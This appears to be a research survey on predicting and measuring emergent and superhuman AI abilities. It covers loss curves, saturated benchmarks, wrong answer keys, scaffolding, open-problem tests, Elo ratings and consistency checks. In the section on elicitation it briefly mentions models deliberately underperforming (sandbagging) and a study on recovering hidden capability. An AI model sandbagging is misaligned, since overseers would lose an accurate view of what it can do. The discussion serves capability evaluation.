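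Chance can also produce jumps. Developers start a network from random values, and two networks that differ only in those values may end up with different abilities. Gray's small transformers, for example, learned the missing rule in only some runs, though the runs also differed in which part of it was missing. If each run either finds a rule or doesn't, and larger models find it more often, the average over many runs may rise smoothly with model size while any single run shows a jump. Frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat a full-size run, so they see only one result and cannot easily tell whether a new ability came from reaching a threshold in size or from good luck.

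Later work has mostly narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in a small model that appeared at the same time in several continuous measures, including the length of the words it wrote and the variety of its vocabulary. The paper presents this as evidence of a real reorganization, which researchers can also look for in a model's internals. However, a small model starting to form proper words is very different from a large model starting to prove theorems.

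### How to see an ability before it appears

Forecasters usually predict test scores in two steps. They first estimate how the probability of correct answers will change with more training, and then how that probability translates into a score. The second step is difficult when all the models they can study score zero.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on examples of a task, which let the ability appear in models that would otherwise have failed. With more examples, it appeared in weaker models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to estimate how strong a model would need to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

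The method could predict when an ability will emerge from models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed for it to emerge. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that gives about seven months' warning. This lead would not have been enough for the Word in Context test, because PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Snell and colleagues say they don't understand why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already had. They also warn that training on one narrow task may not work for agents, which must combine many skills. Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task done well, which is a more basic obstacle for superhuman abilities because people can't collect examples of something no one has done and wouldn't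 think to look for an ability no one has imagined.

Repeated sampling needs no examples. Researchers let a small model try a problem until it succeeds, then estimate its success rate from the number of tries. Suppose three models, each trained with four times the computation of the one before, solve a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries, once in 100 and once in 10. With one try at each of 100 problems, the weakest would almost certainly score zero, and the jump to the strongest would look sudden. But as powers of ten, the success rates are 10^−4, 10^−2 and 10^−1, so the exponent halves each time. If that continued, the next two models would succeed at rates of 10^−0.5 and 10^−0.25, or 32 and 56 percent.

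The method can be very accurate under good conditions. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), Hu and colleagues used it to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write programs before they trained it, and the prediction was off by only 0.05 percent. But the model was small, the task was familiar and could be checked automatically, and the method works only if the pattern found in smaller models continues.

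Estimating a low success rate also takes many attempts. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, 100,000 tries will yield about ten successes, and an estimate based on ten successes is typically off by about a third. If a million tries all fail, the success rate is probably below three in a million, though it may not be zero. The method also needs a reliable verifier to pick out the rare successes.

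*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds that performance predictions are much less developed for tasks in which a model writes its own answer, such as a proof, than for multiple-choice tasks. It mentions a study of 46 tasks, none of which required the model to write its own answer. Results on tasks that do require this also depend on the temperature and on how researchers sample the attempts. A model that finds an unusual proof once in 10,000 tries at temperature 1 may never find it near temperature zero.

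### The pretraining-loss record of 2026

Du and colleagues found that abilities depend on loss. If so, a developer's loss record should show how quickly its models are approaching new abilities. Pachocki published OpenAI's record in November 2026, and it is the longest that outsiders can examine. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in it, beginning in February 2026. Their estimate leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model.

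Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, and the best released one, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would enter that range in early 2027 if loss keeps falling at the rate since February, but it would take another year and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate.

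The recent rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the 2026 drop came from OpenAI catching up.

Anthropic's loss record gives this some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. The figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI publication 机器之心. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their values can't be compared, but each company's rate can be compared with its own past. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.237 in the best released model, about the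 same rate, and to 0.225 in the best internal one, about twice the rate. 机器之心 describes a steep drop in 2026, but on these figures the drop is steeper than before only if unreleased models are counted, and the increase in rate is still far less than sevenfold.

OpenAI's curve may also contain a measurement error. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. If a new scheme makes tokens 10 percent longer on average, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 10 percent higher loss per token, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. The change could distort comparisons between early and later models, but it would not explain the recent drop unless OpenAI had changed the scheme again in 2026.

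### Why loss does not say which abilities will follow

Loss does not measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. 机器之心 compares OpenAI's figures with an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

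The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but a lower score. Anyone judging these models by loss alone would have picked the wrong one as the most capable.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, these accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). The results were similar for loss on code, web text and other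 material, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve is misleading merely because it uses code. Ivanov doubts that the exact fraction applies to the leading closed models.

Measured capabilities can also lag behind improvements in loss. METR found that progress on capability indices sped up much less in 2026 than progress in OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis METR published on December 5 that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR's note went through less review than its usual reports.

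Pretraining loss is an average over every token, and a particular ability may affect very few of them. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a mathematical proof, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, its overall loss falls by only 0.0001. Learning a programmer's indentation habits could lower it much more. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in the text, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

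Averaging also explains how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a model acquires thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, the average will look like steady improvement. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that the next ability will appear gradually.

Conversely, a small change in the average loss can greatly change the probability a model gives to a long text. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was 0.91, and a model with a loss of 0.76 would be only slightly better at predicting any one token. But the difference compounds, and over 100 tokens the better model gives the actual passage a probability about three million times higher. We can't tell from the loss whether those gains came from understanding the program or from knowing the company's style.

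So far, people have matched abilities to levels of loss only after the abilities appeared. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter points out that a loss of 0.80 on an older text benchmark doesn't explain why a model is useful at that level, largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. In a remark Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky made the same complaint about OpenAI's chart, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would come at which level. Pachocki's own forecast gives a range of loss but doesn't name an ability that will appear there.

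## How an ability can escape existing tests

Nobody can predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, so developers have to test each new model to find out. They can test only for abilities that someone thought of, using questions that someone knew how to write and grade. All-or-nothing scoring can cause these tests to miss an ability, and so can several other problems, most of which have already led researchers to underestimate real models.

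### Abilities nobody has looked for

The simplest possibility is that no test for the ability exists. Researchers recognized this early in the study of emergence. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to enter a prompt that requires them. Later that year, Wei and colleagues wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks that models can do when given a few examples.

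Ganguli and colleagues also found a case of this. People did not usually test large language models as recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like. When the researchers tried it, larger models did better, with hardly any data made for the task.

The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* reports that Jason Wei counted 137 emergent abilities in the models of the time. Researchers had found 118 of them, or 86 percent, using two large collections of tests. So they had found new abilities mostly where they already had many tests, and The Decoder suggests that others may remain undiscovered for lack of a benchmark. We can't infer from the count how many others there are or whether any matter.

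This problem is probably worse for abilities beyond human reach, because people base tests on things that people do. Bar exams exist because there are lawyers, but no profession does work that is beyond humans, so nobody has written an exam for that work.

Even when a good test exists, published results often describe models that are no longer the best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of about 12,000 papers, found that the tested models were typically about 10 points behind the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's version of that index, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are 10 points apart.

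### Questions that are too easy

If a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show how much better it is than the test requires. A method from educational testing, called item response theory, makes this exact. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

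p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the chance rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. The information that one answer gives about the model's ability is

I = a² · p · (1 − p)

With a = 1, a question matched to the model's level provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. For a question five units below that level, p is 0.9933 and the information is 0.0066, about 1/38 as much. A test's information is the sum of its questions' information, so 100 of these easy questions provide less than three matched ones.

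Suppose a new model improves by one unit. Its expected score rises from 50 to 73 percent on the matched questions, but only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent on the easy ones. The gain on the easy questions is about half a question in a hundred, which a single error in the answer key could hide.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that, by the usual estimate, many benchmark questions carry almost no information about a given model, most often when the model is among the weakest or strongest. A benchmark can avoid this problem for a while by including very hard questions. In *GIM* (2026), a set of 820 tasks, the best model had an estimated ability of about 1.6, and many of the tasks were harder than that.

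Humanity's Last Exam shows how briefly a harder test can stay difficult for AI models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because models were scoring above 90 percent on popular tests. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for a prize pool of $500,000. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent. In February 2026, Texas A&M University (2026) still described it as an exam that current AI systems "consistently fail". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had scored 74.2 percent by November.

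Fable 5.2 could use tools such as web search, which makes the comparison with the early scores somewhat unfair. But R&D World (2026) lists an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at 59.0 percent without tools, so most of the rise doesn't depend on tools.

If all the questions were equally difficult and a were 1, the rise from 8 to 74.2 percent would be a gain of 3.5 units. Another gain of that size would take the score to 99 percent, where each question would give about 24 times less information than a matched one. But the questions vary in difficulty, so the score will probably rise more slowly near the top. The answer key will also contain some errors, which could keep the score well below 99 percent.

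Companies that compare models already replace their tests often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because models had saturated it. The index now uses HLE-Diamond, which its *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

### When the answer key is wrong

A model that knows more than the people who wrote a test's answer key will lose points wherever it is right and the key is wrong. If the key is right on 90 percent of the questions, a perfect model scores 90 percent, while a model that repeats all the key's mistakes and gets everything else right scores 100 percent.

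Something like this happened in October 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 calculations in theoretical physics from experts who had solved them but not published the answers. One was to find how long a certain kind of black hole takes to reach a turning point in the release of its information. The expert who contributed it needed about a day, even though he could adapt his own earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than $3 each.

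Astra's score was lower at first because its answers to several other problems didn't match the experts'. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, who found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers to these problems were all correct. If there were five such problems, a researcher who trusted the original key would have reported 88 percent instead of 98.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six older benchmarks. One problem was to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls of weight P together while a fourth rests on top. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18, but the automatic grader gave the model zero. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 cases in which the model had apparently failed and found only four real mistakes.

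Corrected scores were much higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. That is a change from about 96 right answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the whole rise came from removing questions. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so any defects that helped the model stayed in.

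CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about solids and liquids, gives cleaner evidence. The physicists kept 49 of the problems and repaired 29 of those. With the same grader before and after the repairs, the model's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, the published score was 32.3 percent, but the same model scored 82.6 percent on 56 of the 70 challenges in their original wording. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in grading, because they had no access to the official answers and derived their own.

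In all these cases, experts could recognize the right answer once they looked again, but they may be unable to if an answer is far beyond them. Moshkovitz found the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture almost impossible to read without AI help. Without a Lean certificate, a grader in her position might have had to mark the conjecture as unproven. Outside mathematics, graders usually have no such certificate.

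### When ordinary prompting falls short

A model's score also depends on how people run the model. Wei and colleagues describe an early example, in which researchers asked models to write out intermediate steps before answering. On math word problems, this helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so people who tested those models without asking for the steps underestimated them.

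Much of the work of drawing out a model's abilities now goes into scaffolds, the programs around a model that tell it when to plan, use a tool or check its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of real programming tasks with little work on the scaffold and 62.2 percent with a lot. For this reason, METR treats its estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete as lower bounds.

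| What changed | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More work on elicitation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% |
| Tools added | GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Tools added | Claude Opus 4.8 | Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Further training | Qwen, 35 billion parameters | FrontierScience | 61% | 72% |

The two results with tools are from R&D World. The last row is from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*. They trained the model on artificially generated physics problems, which may have taught it some physics, so the gain isn't clear evidence of a latent ability. A few examples can't teach much, so a large gain from them is better evidence that the model already had the ability. A model may also underperform deliberately, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional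 networks* (2026) describes training on a small number of correct demonstrations as a strong way to recover the hidden ability.

The same doubt applies to scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.76 on average, and to 0.91 with the best scaffold. According to the paper, the stronger model does the structural reasoning once and the small one handles the remaining cases, so part of the ability was in the scaffold.

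Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The most capable Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most on the harder tasks, where its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold. Starace had predicted that better models would need less help, which is plausible because they can plan for themselves. *AI4AI at Test-Time* does find that scaffolds help less when there are fewer errors left to correct.

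That figure excludes runs that a software bug may have affected. Including those runs and counting failed ones as wrong makes the difference 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to assume the gap will close by itself.

Refusals can lower scores too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing fell on tests that scored refusals as failures. A safeguard can therefore hide knowledge that a model has.

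### What an average conceals

Many people compare models by a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such index, a weighted average of nine tests. If a model's score rose from 30 to 60 percent on a test that counts for 5 percent of the index, the index would rise by 1.5 points, the same as if the model had gained 1.5 points on every test. None of the nine is devoted to proving theorems, so a model could become better at mathematics than any human mathematician with little change in its index score. The company measures vision, speech and skill in languages other than English separately from the index.

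Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 shows how uneven progress can be. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, scores rose from 83.5 to 89.3 percent at using a computer, but from 27.6 to 64.9 percent at controlling a simulated robot. Someone who saw only the average of the two scores would think the model had improved moderately at both.

The item-response formula has the same weakness when θ is a single number. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the formula then implies a model with higher ability is more likely to succeed on every question. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on scientific research tasks (68.1 to 58.7 percent) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2 to 67.7 percent). A single ability number for each model cannot produce both results, except by chance. The paper addresses this by also giving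 each model and each question a position on a map, so that a model does worse than its overall ability suggests on questions far from it.

A single score is sometimes enough to summarize a test's results. In *TheoPhysEval*, Astra with web access solved every problem that any of the other four agents solved. We would expect this pattern if all 50 problems require much the same skill. A test that mixes dissimilar skills needs separate scores, and an ability unlike all the others may need its own test.

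### One model or a team

Most benchmarks measure one agent working alone for a limited time. In the knowledge-work test with the most weight in Artificial Analysis's index, an agent has up to 500 steps for each task and no access to the internet or its earlier work. These limits make the comparison fair and affordable, but the test doesn't measure what a large team of agents could do over several weeks.

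R&D World's table directly compares single agents with teams on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team, so the team failed on 44 percent fewer questions. For Opus 4.8, using a team raised the score from 84.3 to 88.5 percent. In Starace's results, however, a planner, a worker and a reviewer did better than one agent on the harder tasks when all three were Anthropic models, but not when they were from Google or OpenAI.

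These are small teams on short tasks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and Axiom had dozens of agents work for 24 days on the classification of finite simple groups. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown that a team could finish such a project. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, so a developer that tested only single agents could miss progress along that route. But testing teams properly would be expensive, and a 24-day project is hard to repeat often enough for a reliable score.

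### Tests that overstate ability

Tests can also make models look better than they are, so we can't treat every score as a minimum. This happens most obviously when answers leak. A model that can solve half the questions on a test on its own, and has seen the answers to a fifth of them, will score 60 percent. Humanity's Last Exam is public, and people discuss its questions online, where a model with web access can find them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of how Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, lists the company's precautions. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the records of each attempt, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up. These checks can't catch answers that the model learned in training.

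*TheoPhysEval* avoids the most obvious leaks because its answers were unpublished. But some of the experts had used AI tools to work on their problems, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked that way. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search. Many of the problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized much of the literature. That knowledge is useful, and no physicist has as much of it, but it is different from the ability to discover something.

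A test made of narrow tasks can mislead even when its answers haven't leaked. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known method gives a new result. In physics, this kind of calculation comes after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and found a version that can be solved. They say their impression is that AI agents working alone have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, tend to propose uninteresting problems, and are poor at switching to an easier problem when they get stuck. An AI could therefore score 98 percent on the test and still be a poor physicist in these other respects.

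Audits can also introduce a bias, because people have a reason to check both the model's answer and the key when the two differ, but hardly anyone checks when they agree. An error that the model shares with the experts will therefore count as a success.

In every case above, researchers had underestimated an ability that people also have, such as writing programs or calculating the tension in a rope. The closest to an exception is *TheoPhysEval*, where the model was right and the experts were wrong, but the experts found their own mistakes once they knew where to look. These cases establish that a score can be 30 points too low, but not that tests have missed a qualitatively superhuman ability.

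### When the claim can be tested

The claim that models have abilities no test has found is very probably true, in the sense that nobody has tried every task. But it is nearly useless because no observation could count against it, so it gives us no reason to expect anything in particular from a model. The list of possible tasks is endless, and if a search fails, a believer can always say that the researchers used the wrong prompt. One could make the same claim about a model as weak as GPT-2.

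The claim is worth testing only if the people making it specify beforehand the ability, a method of looking for it, and the result that would count as its absence. Suppose they claim that a certain model can predict the melting points of new compounds more accurately than any chemist or existing program. Researchers could choose 300 compounds whose melting points nobody has measured, and agree on the prompts, the tools and a short course of training on compounds with known melting points. The model would predict the melting points before a laboratory measured them. The ability would count as absent if the model's average error was at least as large as that of the best chemist or program under every one of these conditions.

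A negative result would not prove that the ability is absent, but it could make it much less likely. How much less depends on how good the search was. Suppose we start by giving the ability a 10 percent chance of existing, and the search would find it 80 percent of the time if it did. After a failed search, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 percent

If the search would find the ability only 10 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that the model has it just to 9 percent, so the failure is almost no evidence that the ability is absent. Researchers can estimate how good a search is by training a model to have a similar ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, then counting how often the search finds it.

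## Tests that can register unexpected or superhuman abilities

The melting-point experiment could reveal an ability beyond any chemist's, but only because someone thought to ask about melting points and a laboratory could measure them. To find abilities that nobody expected, or that exceed those of the test's writers, researchers need to recognize success without knowing the answer beforehand. The most direct way is to give a model unsolved problems.

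### Open problems with checkable answers

A model can't copy the solution to an open problem, and solving one goes beyond what people have done so far. Grading such solutions is difficult, so for FrontierMath: Open Problems the research group Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The number of ways to fill the grid has more than 134,000 digits, but checking a proposed grid takes only 222,778 comparisons between rows.

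By July 2026 the set had 50 problems. Mathematicians had proposed them, and an editorial board had sorted them into four tiers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the lowest tier as problems at least ten years old that two independent teams have worked on. A solution in the highest tier would interest the median mathematician, even one from another field. Epoch runs each leading model four times on every problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run.

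Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI settled a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch later dropped the problem because it wasn't notable enough. The Decoder reported a second solution in August, when AI had not solved any problems in the two highest tiers. On August 12, Epoch provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which Claude had found with a team of three people. The day before, it had credited another solution to people because one of its authors said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases. Epoch retires solved problems and publishes no percentage score for this set.

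This design has several weaknesses. It favors problems that ask for a concrete object, and AI may be unusually good at those. Epoch also guesses that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution that its programs could check, so even a perfect system might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50. In July, Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

A second Epoch benchmark avoids most of this by requiring a proof in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, picked the conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. The later count in the table comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath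 Erdős* (2026).

| Who tried, and how | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, one attempt each | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release), one attempt | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, with or without AI, by October 29, 2026 | 17 |

The two solutions in the standard run cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, and Adamczewski and Bloom think each set of proofs contains three distinct arguments, so these two successes were not luck. But Astra solved none of the 56 other conjectures that Epoch tried at least twice, over 172 attempts in total.

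Within two months of the benchmark's announcement, 12 of the remaining 63 problems had been solved, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. The earlier failures showed only what one model could not do with one set-up and budget, not that the problems were beyond current AI. The Lean requirement may also hide ability, because a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget rebuilding the standard theorems it needs.

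Knowing that an AI solved a conjecture isn't enough to know what kind of ability it used. Bloom expects most solutions to his 68 conjectures would contain important new ideas, but says some may need only a small change to a known method. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the best AI results so far had applied known techniques.

### First Proof

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a solution certainly exists, and experts can judge how a model found its own. In the first round, held in February 2026, the organizers released ten problems, gave the public a week to solve them, then released the answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* credited OpenAI with solving five, while Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, saw the round as a sign that AI was not about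 to replace mathematicians. Nobody had formally graded the models' answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the second round of tests themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They collected ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three scaffolds that university teams had built around public models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees.

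At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, meaning its proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. On two others, the best attempt might have worked after substantial repair, and no system made progress on a problem in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven basically right. With only ten problems, a score of seven is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

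A month earlier, the organizers had tried the same ten problems on several leading models, including GPT-5.5 at its highest ordinary settings, with a 30-minute limit. None solved any of them. Better scaffolds, a stronger version of the model and more time thus raised the score from zero to six or seven out of ten.

The referees also found things a Lean check would have missed. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed them. On another problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof the contributor had already published, and several solutions copied its wording and even its labels without citing it. Many solutions covered the routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hard ones.

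First Proof can reveal an unexpected approach, but it can't show that an AI has gone beyond people, because people had already solved all of its problems. It also tests only proofs, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### Why failures have to be counted

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Willison (2026) made the same point about OpenAI's ten August proofs. He says each cost under $2,000, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If it tried 12 problems in total, we should expect its model to solve most similar problems, but if it tried 1,000, we should expect it to solve about one in a hundred.

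OpenAI did give a total for October, and Leech and colleagues point out that the resulting success rate of 9 percent is far below the 45 percent in an earlier announcement. Both rates are impressive, but they describe very different tools. The prompts also matter, because a prompt can contain a mathematician's best idea. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

The number of attempts also affects how far we can trust the successes. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad proofs. If a model tries 4,000 problems and solves 10, the grader will also accept about 40 bad proofs, so about four fifths of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If the model tries 20 problems and solves 10, the grader will probably accept no bad proofs. In mathematics, a Lean proof largely removes this risk.

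In June 2026, Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts at its original open problems. Mathematicians don't usually publish their own failed attempts either, so it is hard to say what success rate an AI would have to beat.

### Contests without a top score

In a contest, nobody needs to know the best answer. Two players compete, the rules decide who wins, and a player stronger than everyone else will beat everyone else. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess. Player A's expected score against player B is

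E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game, A's rating changes by

K · (S − E)

where S is the actual score and K sets the speed of adjustment. A player who is 400 points ahead has an expected score of 0.91. With K = 20, winning adds only 1.8 points, while losing costs 18.2.

Elo ratings can easily register superhuman ability. A chess program with an expected score of 0.99 against the world champion is rated about 800 points higher, even though no person could have written an answer key for its moves. A still stronger program can be rated by playing the first one, so the ratings of programs that play only each other can keep rising long after people are too weak to be useful opponents.

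The rating scale has no upper limit, but the game itself may limit how high ratings can go. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so neither could earn a higher rating than the other by being more intelligent. Also, most intellectual work isn't a contest with a clear winner. Some websites rate chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so the ratings measure what voters like. Once voters can't understand either answer, their votes are weak evidence of which is better.

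A rating also doesn't show which ability produced it. A chess program that has memorized openings to move 30 and plays ordinary chess afterward could have the same rating as one that knows no openings but plays endgames perfectly. To tell them apart, a tester would have to start games from unfamiliar positions, remove the opening library, or limit how far each program can search. The rating formula uses only differences in strength between opponents, so it can't represent three players where A reliably beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It would give all three the same rating and predict even games.

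A very high rating can also hide a serious weakness. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any professional. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for the first one's mistakes. The Go program misjudged a kind of position that its usual opponents rarely produced.

### Looking for contradictions

A judge can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and an AI gives them chances of 50, 40 and 30 percent. The total is 120 percent, which is 20 points too high, so at least one of the three forecasts must be too high by nearly 7 points.

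Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, by changing positions in ways that should not affect the evaluation. For example, a position without pawns has the same value when the board is rotated, if neither side can castle. The engine's evaluations were usually consistent, but the researchers also found equivalent positions to which it gave opposite evaluations.

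They also asked GPT-4 to forecast events whose outcomes nobody knew yet. It sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse and then better over the years, although a record can't get worse. In a third test, on legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

This method requires a set of related questions and a rule that links the right answers. Each contradiction it finds proves at least one error, but a lack of contradictions proves very little. A forecaster who knows nothing about three candidates can still be consistent by giving each a one-third chance, and a chess engine that rated every position as even would always pass the rotation test.

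Contradictions don't rule out superhuman ability either, since Leela contradicted itself and still played better than any human. Consistency checks are best for finding where a strong system is unreliable. To detect an unexpected strength, researchers have to combine them with a way to confirm that an answer is right, such as waiting for the election result.

### Letting a model search for abilities

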